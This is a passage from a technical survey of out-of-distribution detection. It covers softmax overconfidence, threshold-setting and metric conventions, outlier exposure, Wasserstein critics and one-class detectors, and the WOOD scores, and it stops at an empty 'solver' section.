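# Out-of-distribution detection with Wasserstein critics and synthetic outliers

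## Scores, thresholds, rejection regions and the Wasserstein distance

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits may receive a letter. None of its ten possible answers is right, so a detector should reject the letter or pass it to a person. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the term to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which also turned existing datasets into the first standard tests.

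OOD detection differs from OOD generalization, which aims to build models that keep working when the data shift. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) treats them as separate problems with very different methods. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a classifier that knows dogs, because "dog" is one of its labels. An image is OOD if its class is not among those labels. Researchers call this change semantic shift, and most image detectors are designed to detect it.

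One family of detectors uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are by the least work needed to move the mass of one until it matches the other. *WOOD* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses this distance to score single images. *SEE-OoD* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adds a network that generates artificial outliers during training. Both start from an ordinary image classifier and try to correct its overconfidence.

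### Why a classifier can be confident about the unfamiliar

A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ raw numbers, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax probabilities sum to one for every input, which leaves no probability for "none of these classes". The exponential also turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. With two classes, a logit that is larger by 5 gives its class a probability of 99.3%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, its mean confidence was 91%.

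Training does little to prevent this. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained to tell cats from dogs needs only the features that separate them. An airplane that has one of those features can get a confident label, even if it barely resembles either animal. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its internal features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily, because training had not required it to separate the two. A detector that measured distance in those features ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

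*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's highest softmax probability to 1. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and copy positive ones, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, the logits are a linear function plus a constant, $Vx+a$. As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually stays inside one region, where the logits are $\alpha Vx+a$. The lead of the top class then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so its softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem requires only that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows, a condition that ordinary trained networks almost certainly meet.

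Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled without bound, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably designed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence, and that in ReLU networks this class dominates the original ones far from the data.

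### From a score to a rejection region

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input, with higher values meaning "more likely OOD", and compares it with a threshold $\eta$. The rejection region is the set of inputs it refuses:

$$R_\eta=\{x : S(x)>\eta\}.$$

The score function determines the shape of the rejection region. Changing the threshold only grows or shrinks the region by moving its boundary from one contour line of the score to another. If an airplane scores as more familiar than most cats, any threshold that rejects the airplane also rejects most of the cats.

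The simplest score in common use is the maximum-softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, which is the negative of the largest class probability, or one minus that probability, which gives the same ranking. The baseline can work despite the 91% confidence on noise because detection needs only an ordering, and real digits tend to get even higher confidence. It ranked a noise image as stranger than a digit about 90% of the time. It did somewhat worse on letters in computer typefaces (85%), where the classifier's mean confidence was 92%. Nearly a decade later, Li and colleagues, who reject the whole approach in principle, still describe the baseline as highly competitive.

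To choose the threshold, fix the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector must accept, usually 95%. Suppose 10,000 in-distribution images are available that played no part in training. Compute their scores, sort them from low to high, and put $\eta$ at the 9,500th. The detector then refuses the 500 images above it. In symbols, $\eta$ solves

$$\Pr_{x\sim \text{in}}\big[S(x)>\eta\big]=0.05.$$

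The threshold calculation uses no OOD images. The threshold is set to reject one in twenty in-distribution inputs, but the share of OOD inputs it catches is unknown until someone tests it.

Wang and colleagues set their threshold on the in-distribution test images. Separate validation images would be cleaner, though with 10,000 of them the sampling error in the 95% rate is only about 0.2 percentage points. Tuning on the outliers is a more serious concern. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, presented ODIN, a detector that adjusts the softmax and slightly perturbs each image before scoring it. They chose its two settings separately for every OOD dataset, using 1,000 images held out from that dataset, which a deployed detector would not have. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co.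 for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, therefore recommend one threshold for all test sets, tuned either on in-distribution data or on validation outliers that are not used in the final test.

### The metrics and their several names

OOD inputs are the positive class, so the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector accepts, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of OOD inputs that it rejects. The false negative rate (FNR) is one minus TPR, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts.

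Some papers make in-distribution the positive class instead, and every name flips. When Liang and colleagues report a false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, they mean the share of OOD images accepted while 95% of in-distribution images are accepted. Wang and colleagues call the same quantity FNR at 95% TNR. Song and colleagues report its complement, TPR at 95% TNR. So, with $\eta$ set as above,

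$$\text{FPR95}=\text{FNR at 95\% TNR}=1-\text{TPR at 95\% TNR}=\Pr_{x\sim \text{out}}\big[S(x)\le\eta\big].$$

ODIN's best-known result is an FPR95 of 4.3% with CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) as the familiar data. The same result would appear in WOOD's tables as an FNR of 0.043 and in SEE-OoD's plots as a TPR of 95.7%.

"FPR95" does not always mean this. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD as positive, and so do Zhang and colleagues. Their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs rejected when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs, so the threshold depends on the OOD test set.

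| Work | Positive class | Reported figure | Held fixed | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | in-distribution | FPR at 95% TPR | 95% of in-distribution accepted | OOD accepted |
| Wang and colleagues | OOD | FNR at 95% TNR | 95% of in-distribution accepted | OOD accepted |
| Song and colleagues | OOD | TPR at 95% TNR | 95% of in-distribution accepted | OOD rejected |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | OOD | FPR95 | 95% of OOD rejected | in-distribution rejected |
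| Zhang and colleagues | OOD | FPR@95 | 95% of OOD rejected | in-distribution rejected |

The two meanings of FPR95 can give very different values. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated scores for several hypothetical detectors. One rejected 46% of in-distribution inputs at the threshold that rejected 95% of OOD inputs, but accepted 80% of OOD inputs at the threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution inputs. From here on, FPR95 means the second rate, the share of OOD inputs accepted, unless the text says otherwise.

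AUROC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input, and it stays the same if the classes are swapped and the sign of the score is reversed. Random scores give 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, two detectors can both reach 100% even if one leaves a wide gap between the two groups of scores and the other leaves almost none. When the gap is narrow, a small error in the threshold can misclassify many inputs.

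### Outlier exposure

All the scores so far leave the classifier as it is. Hendrycks and colleagues retrain it on a set of real outliers, teaching it to be unsure about them. They call the method outlier exposure. For a classifier $f$ with class probabilities $f_k(x)$, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x')\Big].$$

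The first term is the usual penalty for giving the right class a low probability. The second is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all $K$ classes. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. At test time the detector is still the maximum-softmax baseline.

For the CIFAR experiments, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after images that also appear in CIFAR were removed. Ten further passes through the training data raised the average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for the harder CIFAR-100. The training also helped with quite different outliers. For example, a classifier of house numbers trained with only natural photographs as outliers could flag emojis. Crude artificial outliers, made by distorting images with noise, did not improve detection of new kinds of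 OOD input, because the classifier memorised the noise pattern.

Such results mean little if the test outliers resemble the training outliers too closely. Zhang and colleagues require that the two sets share no categories, and they admit that the first version of their benchmark broke this rule, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Li and colleagues go further and argue that outlier exposure does not fix the basic mismatch, because uncertainty about which label fits is different from evidence that no label fits.

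### The Wasserstein distance as a transport problem

Let $p$ and $q$ be two probability vectors over the same $K$ classes, and let the cost matrix $M$ list the price $M_{ij}$ of moving one unit of probability from class $i$ to class $j$. A transport plan $P$ states how much to move along each route. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W(p,q;M)=\min_{P\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}M_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=p_i,\ \ \sum_i P_{ij}=q_j.$$

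Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, with a ground distance of 1 between cat and dog and 3 between either animal and truck. Let $p=(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1)$ and $q=(0.2,\,0.5,\,0.3)$. To turn $p$ into $q$, cat must lose 0.5, dog must gain 0.3 and truck must gain 0.2. Moving 0.3 from cat to dog and 0.2 from cat to truck gives a total of $0.3\times1+0.2\times3=0.9$. Moving 0.5 from cat to dog and then 0.2 from dog to truck also produces $q$, but the total is 1.1. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total, 0.9. It would be 0.5 if every pair of different classes were 1 apart, so it depends on the ground distances as well as on $p$ and $q$.

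The problem is trivial when the target is a one-hot vector, which puts all its probability on one class, because the only plan is to move all the mass to that class. From $p$, the transport cost is $0.2\times1+0.1\times3=0.5$ to "certainly cat", 1.0 to "certainly dog" and 2.7 to "certainly truck". The Wasserstein score in WOOD and SEE-OoD is the smallest of these costs.

For distributions over a continuous space, such as images or feature vectors, the same idea reads

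$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\gamma}\,\lVert u-v\rVert,$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing draws $u$ from $P$ with draws $v$ from $Q$. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, stress an advantage over the older Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergences: the distance stays informative when the distributions do not overlap. Put all of $P$ at the point 0 on a line and all of $Q$ at the point $t$. The Wasserstein distance is $|t|$ and shrinks smoothly as the points approach each other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at $\log 2$ until they coincide, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite.

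### The dual form and the critic

The same distance has a second formula, its dual form, with no transport plan in it:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{f}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[f(x)]\Big),\qquad |f(x)-f(x')|\le\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The supremum is over all functions $f$ whose slope never exceeds 1. For any pairing of $u$ with $v$, the difference $f(u)-f(v)$ is at most the distance between them, so the difference in means is at most the average distance between paired points. The supremum therefore cannot exceed the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest such average over all pairings. Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality is the theorem that the two are equal.

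In the three-class example, the costs obey the triangle inequality, so the slope limit becomes $|f_i-f_j|\le M_{ij}$. Setting $f$ to 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck satisfies every limit. The mean of $f$ is then 2.5 under $p$ and 1.6 under $q$. The difference, 0.9, equals the cost of the plan found above, so no plan can have a lower cost.

The maximising function is called the critic. A Wasserstein GAN has two networks, one that generates artificial data and one that learns to approximate the critic. Although the Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions, the critic assigns a number to each input, so it could serve as an OOD score.

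### Three places to measure the distance

Papers on OOD detection use the word "Wasserstein" for three kinds of comparison. The first is between sets of inputs. *Out-of-distribution Detection and Generation using Soft Brownian Offset Sampling and Autoencoders* (2021) measures how far sets of synthetic outliers lie from the original data, and *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) uses a Wasserstein GAN, whose loss compares generated inputs with real ones. This kind of distance describes a dataset or a generator, and isn't enough on its own to determine whether to reject a particular image.

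The distance can also compare sets of internal features. In their first experiment, Caron and colleagues reduced 100-dimensional data to two hidden factors and compared the factors of each incoming batch with those of the training data. They proved that such a test, which accepts or rejects whole batches, catches a shifted batch with probability approaching 1 as the batch grows, if the distance times the square root of the batch size grows without limit.

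The last comparison is between two vectors of class probabilities for one input. In their second experiment, Caron and colleagues use MNIST digits as the familiar data and pictures of clothing as OOD. They measure the distance from the softmax output to the uniform vector, so a small distance indicates an outlier. WOOD and SEE-OoD instead measure the distance from the softmax output to the nearest one-hot vector, so a large distance indicates an outlier. The score used by Caron and colleagues had an AUROC of 85.3%, against 84.8% for plain entropy and 79.9% for the maximum softmax. Half a point over entropy on one pair of datasets is weak evidence for the transport distance, and the theorem about growing batches doesn't apply when images are tested one at a time.

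The Wasserstein distance behaves well even when two distributions do not overlap. This matters for images and features, which may occupy separate parts of a very large space. The advantage over older divergences largely disappears for softmax outputs, which always overlap because they give every class some positive probability. A distance between class probabilities also ignores everything else about the image. If the classifier gives an airplane and a cat the same output vector, they get the same score under any cost matrix, and only a change to the classifier can separate them.

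## Using the critic of a Wasserstein GAN as the detector

The critic of a trained Wasserstein GAN tends to give real data higher values than generated data, so the negative of its output can serve as an OOD score. The training needs no class labels. Some other detectors use a Wasserstein GAN only to generate outliers for another network.

### The training loop

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, introduced the method. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an artificial sample $G(z)$, and the training of the critic $f$ maximises

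$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z}[f(G(z))],$$

which is the dual formula for the Wasserstein distance, with one neural network in place of the supremum over all functions. The generator's training raises $\mathbb{E}_z[f(G(z))]$, which pushes its samples towards places where the critic's value is high.

In each critic step, the algorithm draws 64 real images and 64 noise vectors, adjusts the critic's weights to widen the difference in means, and then clips every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01. After every five critic steps, it takes one generator step.

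Without a limit on its slope, the critic could increase the difference indefinitely by scaling up its output. Clipping the weights keeps the slope below some constant $K$, so the largest difference is ideally $K$ times the Wasserstein distance. This factor doesn't affect detection because it leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. Still, Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" (a limit on the slope). A wide clipping range makes training slow, and a narrow one can make the gradients vanish in deep networks.

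Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping also distorts the critic's shape. They fixed the generated distribution at the real data plus Gaussian noise and trained clipped critics as far as they would go. The critics came out much simpler than the optimal ones. As a replacement, they subtracted a gradient penalty from the critic's objective:

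$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\lVert\nabla f(\hat x)\rVert-1)^2\big],\qquad \hat x=\epsilon x+(1-\epsilon)G(z),$$

with $\lambda=10$ and $\epsilon$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each $\hat x$ lies on the line between a real and a generated sample. The target slope is 1 because an optimal critic has exactly that slope along the lines joining samples that the cheapest transport plan pairs up. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) recommends a weaker penalty that acts only on slopes above 1, since the limit permits smaller ones.

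For a detector, where the penalty is applied matters more than its exact form. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) points out that the penalty acts only at the sampled points and leaves much of the space unchecked. An OOD input may well fall there. *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that standard methods failed to enforce the slope limit in its experiments.

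### What the critic's rejection region contains

The critic can serve as a detector with the score $S(x)=-f(x)$ and a threshold chosen on in-distribution data as before. The critic's output has no natural zero and is not a probability. According to *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), only differences in critic values matter. Adding 100 to every value would move the threshold by 100 and would not change any decision.

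The score is also not a density, because the critic is trained to contrast the data with the generator's samples. A one-dimensional example shows how much the score depends on those samples. Let the data be uniform on $[0,1]$ and the generated samples uniform on $[2,3]$. Shifting every data point by 2 turns the first distribution into the second, so the Wasserstein distance is at most 2. The function $f(x)=-x$ respects the slope limit and has a mean of −0.5 on the data and −2.5 on the generated samples. These means differ by 2, so the distance is exactly 2 and $f$ is an optimal critic.

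The score is then $S(x)=x$, and the threshold that accepts 95% of the data is 0.95. An input at −5 is five units from the nearest data point, but its critic value is 5, higher than that of any training point. The detector accepts it. Moving the generated samples changes the verdict, although the data stay the same:

| Generated samples | An optimal critic | Rejected inputs | Input at −5 | Input at 5 |
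|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform on $[2,3]$ | $-x$ | above 0.95 | accepted | rejected |
| uniform on $[-2,-1]$ | $x$ | below 0.05 | rejected | accepted |
| half on each interval | $-\lvert x-0.5\rvert$ | below 0.025 or above 0.975 | rejected | rejected |

Even for fixed data and a fixed generator, the dual problem does not determine the critic everywhere. With generated samples on $[2,3]$, the function $-|x|$ is also optimal because it equals $-x$ from 0 to 3. Its value at −5 is −5, so this critic rejects the input. An optimal critic that equals 0 at 0 can take any value from −5 to 5 at −5. The gradient penalty does not narrow this range, because no line segment between a data point and a generated point passes through −5. A trained network's value at −5 depends on its architecture and initial weights.

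*On the Uniqueness of Kantorovich Potentials* (Staudt, Hundrieser and Munk, 2022) gives conditions under which the optimal dual functions, called Kantorovich potentials, are unique up to an added constant. These conditions cover distributions made of separate pieces. *Quantitative Uniqueness of Kantorovich Potentials* (Ford, 2026) proves uniqueness in settings where paths of finite length connect all points of one distribution's support. In the example, every optimal critic falls with slope 1 from 0 to 3. But this kind of uniqueness does not determine the critic's value at −5, which lies outside both supports, and a detector has to judge such inputs.

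The contrast also weakens as the generator improves. Suppose the generated samples are uniform on $[t,t+1]$, with $t$ shrinking towards zero. The distance is $t$, and $-x$ stays optimal for every positive $t$. With the threshold at 0.95, the detector rejects all generated samples at $t=2$, 55% of them at $t=0.5$ and 15% at $t=0.1$. At $t=0$, where the generator is perfect, it rejects 5%, the same share as for real data. Every function that respects the slope limit is then optimal, including a constant, because all of them have a difference in means of zero, so the training objective no longer determines the critic.

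### The 2018 study

Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018), in *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, tried the critic as a detector at Airbus, where they wanted to find faults in aircraft sensor data. They began with 100,000 two-dimensional points drawn from seven Gaussian clusters whose centres lay on a circle. A standard GAN collapsed onto one cluster. A Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty generated points in all seven, but also some stray points outside them.

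They recorded the lowest and highest critic values on the training data and treated any input whose value fell outside that interval as a possible anomaly. The result looked promising on a map of the plane, but they gave no detection rate. An interval catches some inputs that a single threshold misses. In the one-dimensional example, $-x$ runs from −1 to 0 on the data, so the detector would flag the input −5, where the critic's value is 5. With the equally optimal critic $-\max(x,0)$, it would miss that input because the value there is 0.

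In the second test, Haloui and colleagues trained a convolutional Wasserstein GAN on the MNIST digits 1 to 9 and ran the critic on test images of all ten digits. Its output did not separate the zeros from the other digits. They suspected that this was because the data had 784 dimensions instead of 2, and added that the theoretical case for using the critic alone was unclear. Another possible explanation is that the critic depends on the generator for its negative examples. In the first test, the generator produced stray points around the clusters, close to the anomalies the critic was meant to find, whereas a generator trained on the digits 1 to 9 is unlikely to produce zeros. Either way, the evidence is limited to one plot for one held-out digit.

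They also gave a theoretical argument against the discriminator of an ordinary GAN, which estimates the probability that a sample is real. If $p$ is the density of the data and $g$ that of the generated samples, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+g(x)}.$$

Once the generator matches the data, the optimal discriminator of a standard GAN outputs ½ wherever there are data. The inventor of GANs is quoted as warning that the discriminator "is not a generalized detector of weird things". It separates real data from one specific alternative, the generator's samples.

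So they turned to the generator, which should be unable to reproduce an abnormal input if it has learned only normal data. They first searched for the noise vector whose output came closest to each test image, and the remaining error separated more than half of the zeros well. The search was slow, so they trained an encoder, a second network that finds the noise vector in one pass. They then held out each digit in turn and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when most flagged images are true anomalies and few anomalies are missed. The AUPRC ranged from 51% for the digit 1 to 97% for the digit 0. For every digit, it exceeded the published results of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses and reconstructs images, and of BiGAN, a GAN with a built-in encoder.

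That comparison is less reliable than it looks. The test set contained a fifth of the normal images and all the abnormal ones, so about 36% of it was abnormal, and a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 36%. The worst possible ranking would score about 20%. The 6.3% quoted for the VAE on the digit 1 must therefore come from a test set with a different proportion of abnormal images. The BiGAN figures were read off a graph in another paper.

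### Critics as one signal among several

Most later detectors also pair the critic with a reconstruction error. *Detecting outliers in astronomical images with deep generative networks* (Margalef-Bentabol, Huertas-Company and colleagues, 2020) trained a Wasserstein GAN on 531,922 simulated images of isolated galaxies and used it to look for merging ones. The score combines the pixel error of the best reconstruction with the distance between the critic's internal features for the original and the reconstruction. It does not use the critic's final output.

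At the threshold that accepted 95% of the training images, the detector caught 67% of the mergers with a visible neighbour and 30% of those without one. At the threshold that accepted 85%, it caught 86% and 46% respectively. These rates are probably too high, because the thresholds came from the training images, which a generator may reproduce better than new ones, and because the two groups of galaxies differed markedly in mass and distance.

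Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the critic's output mainly as one term in a sum. *Quantum Gated Recurrent GAN with Gaussian Uncertainty for Network Anomaly Detection* (2025) adds the negated output of a Wasserstein critic to a reconstruction error, after rescaling both to between 0 and 1. *SAGEGAN* (2026), a malware detector, does much the same with the logit of a discriminator. Such sums may work well, but that does not show that the critic contributed to the result.

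*Wasserstein GAN-Based Precipitation Downscaling with Optimal Transport for Enhancing Perceptual Realism* (2025) examines a critic separately from its GAN, which sharpens coarse rainfall maps. The critic generally scored real high-resolution maps above low-resolution ones, and the GAN's own output scored slightly closer to the real maps. The paper suggests using such a critic for data quality control. However, the critic was trained on a similar contrast, so a sharp map of an unprecedented storm would be a harder test.

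Particle physicists also have to deal with untrustworthy values far from the data. *Revealing irregularities through distributional discrepancies in latent space via Stein-witness estimation* (2026) trains a network similar to a critic to contrast collision events with a simulated background. It lowers the scores of events unusually far from the background, where errors in the background model could matter most. This makes sense in a search for new particles, where a false discovery is a serious error. A detector that screens inputs for a classifier needs the opposite correction, because it should reject inputs far from all the training data.

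### Slope-limited networks as one-class detectors

The last row of the table above suggests placing negative samples all around the data as a remedy. Research on image restoration provides a theoretical basis for this. *Adversarial Regularizers in Inverse Problems* (2018) trains a critic to contrast clean images with noisy ones, without a generator. According to *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025), if the clean data lie on a smooth surface and the noise is low, the distance to that surface is an optimal critic. A critic trained with suitable negatives can therefore measure distance from the data.

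Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, built a detector on this idea, called OCSDF. Its target is the signed distance to the edge of the data: positive inside, negative outside, and equal in size to the distance from the edge. The network's layers cannot exceed a slope of 1, so the limit holds everywhere and needs no penalty at sampled points. For a label $y$ of 1 for data and −1 for negatives, the loss is

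$$\lambda\max\big(0,\,m-y f(x)\big)-y f(x).$$

The first term penalizes any sample whose critic output is not on the correct side of zero by at least a margin $m$. The second term is the usual critic objective.

The negatives start spread evenly over the range of possible images. After a few training steps, the algorithm draws fresh negatives, moves each a random part of the way along the network's gradient towards the current edge, and resumes training on them. Béthune and colleagues compare the result to a Wasserstein GAN in which one network serves as both generator and critic.

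They state a theorem that the minimiser of this loss recovers the signed distance, up to the margin, if the negatives fill the space around the data and leave a gap of $2m$. The theorem allows any positive $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ must be large enough for the margin term to outweigh the effect of unevenly placed negatives. For example, suppose the data are uniform on $[0,1]$ with a tiny margin, and 20% of the negatives are on the left and 80% on the right. The signed distance peaks at 0.5. A function with the same slopes that peaks at 0.2 improves the critic term by 0.09 and worsens the margin term by at most $0.18\lambda$, so it has the lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.5.

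*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that if a network's slope is at most 1, the magnitude of its output never exceeds the input's distance to the network's own decision boundary. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) uses the same property to model the surfaces of solid objects. In a detector, a very negative output therefore guarantees that the input is far from the boundary, but an input with an output near zero may also be far away. The slope limit also restricts attacks, because changing an image by a distance $r$ changes its score by at most $r$. Béthune and colleagues use this to compute a certified AUROC, which is a lower bound on the detector's AUROC under any attack of a given size.

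In their image tests, Béthune and colleagues trained on one class and treated the other nine as OOD. On MNIST the mean AUROC was 95.5%, against 94.8% for Deep SVDD, an established one-class network. The certified AUROC was 78.4% for attacks of length 36/255. On CIFAR-10 the detector reached only 57.4%, against 64.8% for Deep SVDD, and when trained on cats and tested on dogs it barely exceeded 55%. Béthune and colleagues attribute this to the use of straight-line distance between pixels, which is a poor measure of what a photograph shows, so the network can learn the distance correctly and still be a poor detector. On tabular data it ranked about seventh of 15 methods on average, even though they picked the best of four margins for each dataset by its final score.

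### DisCoPatch and batch statistics

*DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) returns to an ordinary discriminator that outputs a probability. SEE-OoD's discriminator is also a classifier, not a Wasserstein critic. In *DisCoPatch*, a VAE supplies the negatives, which include both blurry reconstructions of real images and new images generated from noise. The VAE is rewarded during training for fooling the discriminator, so the negatives gradually become more realistic.

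DisCoPatch is unusual in using batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal features by the mean and spread of the batch being processed. Gulrajani and colleagues left it out of their critic because it makes the output for one image depend on the others in the batch, while their penalty applies to each input separately. DisCoPatch uses that dependence. At test time it cuts 64 random patches from one image, normalizes them together and averages their scores, so no other image affects the result.

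Caetano and colleagues first showed the effect on whole images, with ImageNet-1K as the familiar data. When the discriminator used averages stored during training, its AUROC was 38.4% on near-OOD images (those that resemble the familiar ones), which is worse than guessing. When it used the statistics of the current batch, its AUROC was 64.9% for single images, 90.2% for batches of 16 and 100.0% for batches of 256. However, every batch was entirely familiar or entirely OOD, so the results for larger batches measure detection of whole sets of images. Using patches from a single image avoids this problem.

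The patch version also beat two much larger detectors, NNGuide and MOODv2, on near-OOD images, but not on far-OOD images, which differ more obviously. The AUROC figures, in percent, are:

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisCoPatch, 64 patches | 95.1 | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| DisCoPatch, each patch normalized alone | 92.8 | 93.7 | 86.2 |
| NNGuide (RegNet) | 89.2 | 97.8 | 78.5 |
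| MOODv2 | 88.9 | 97.1 | 70.5 |

The paper's abstract gives 95.5% for the corrupted images instead of 97.2%. DisCoPatch took 1.56 milliseconds per image, compared with 31 for NNGuide and 19 for MOODv2.

The largest lead is on corrupted images, which are ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise or fog. This lead is an advantage only if the detector is supposed to reject them. Zhang and colleagues count them as in-distribution, and by that standard a high AUROC in the last column means many false alarms. Differences in how the test datasets were collected or compressed could also account for part of the near-OOD result, because the discriminator is trained without class labels and learns to spot blur and other flaws in generated images. The published ablations, which vary the normalization and the number of patches, do not rule this out.

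## WOOD: a Wasserstein score on the classifier's class probabilities

WOOD is an ordinary image classifier trained with a set of observed outliers. It needs no critic or generator, and its score comes from the class probabilities the classifier already computes. Wang and colleagues released it in 2021 and later published it in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*.

WOOD builds on *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss* (Frogner, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which trained classifiers to reduce the cost of moving the predicted probabilities to the correct label. Confusing two breeds of dog could then be penalized less than confusing a dog with a cat. Outliers have no correct label, so Wang and colleagues instead measure the cost of moving the probabilities to the nearest label.

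### The score and its closed forms

Let $p=(p_1,\dots,p_K)$ be the classifier's probabilities for an input $x$, and let $e_k$ be the one-hot vector for class $k$. The Wasserstein score is

$$S(x)=\min_{k} W(p,e_k;M),$$

and the detector rejects $x$ when $S(x)>\eta$, with $\eta$ set as before. A confident prediction lies close to some one-hot vector and scores near zero, while a prediction spread over many classes is far from all of them.

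As in the example with cats, dogs and trucks, only one transport plan reaches a one-hot vector: each class $i$ sends its whole probability $p_i$ to class $k$. For any cost matrix, the distance is therefore

$$W(p,e_k;M)=\sum_{i} M_{ik}\,p_i.$$

Frogner and colleagues prove this in an appendix. Wang and colleagues use the same fact in their own appendix.

They tried two cost matrices. The binary matrix charges 1 for a move between any two different classes and 0 for staying put. The cost of reaching class $k$ is then $1-p_k$, and the nearest class is the most probable one, so

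$$S_{\text{bin}}(x)=1-\max_k p_k.$$

The "dynamic" matrix changes with the prediction. Its entries are the absolute differences between the elements of $p$ and those of $e_k$, so moving a unit of probability from class $i$ to class $k$ costs $1-p_i$. The total is

$$S_{\text{dyn}}(x)=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)=1-\sum_i p_i^2.$$

This no longer depends on $k$, so all one-hot vectors are equally far from $p$ and the minimum over classes is unnecessary. For the earlier example $p=(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1)$, the binary score is 0.30 and the dynamic score is 0.46. Both scores range from 0 at a one-hot vector to $1-1/K$ at the uniform vector.

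The dynamic matrix is a strange kind of price list. It charges for probability that does not move: in the example, the 0.7 already on "cat" costs $0.7\times0.3=0.21$ to leave there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the matrix is not a metric. The result is better known in statistics as the Gini impurity, which is the chance that two labels drawn independently from $p$ differ. It also has a simple geometric meaning. With $u$ for the uniform vector,

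$$S_{\text{dyn}}(x)=\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)-\lVert p-u\rVert^2,$$

so the dynamic score ranks inputs by ordinary straight-line distance from the uniform vector. Hardly anything of the transport problem is left in it.

At test time, binary WOOD is the maximum-softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel applied to a classifier trained differently, so anything it adds to the baseline has to come from training. Song and colleagues state the formula for this score in a remark and use it throughout SEE-OoD. Wang and colleagues list reliance on the maximum softmax among the weaknesses of earlier detectors, although their binary score also relies on it.

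### The solver

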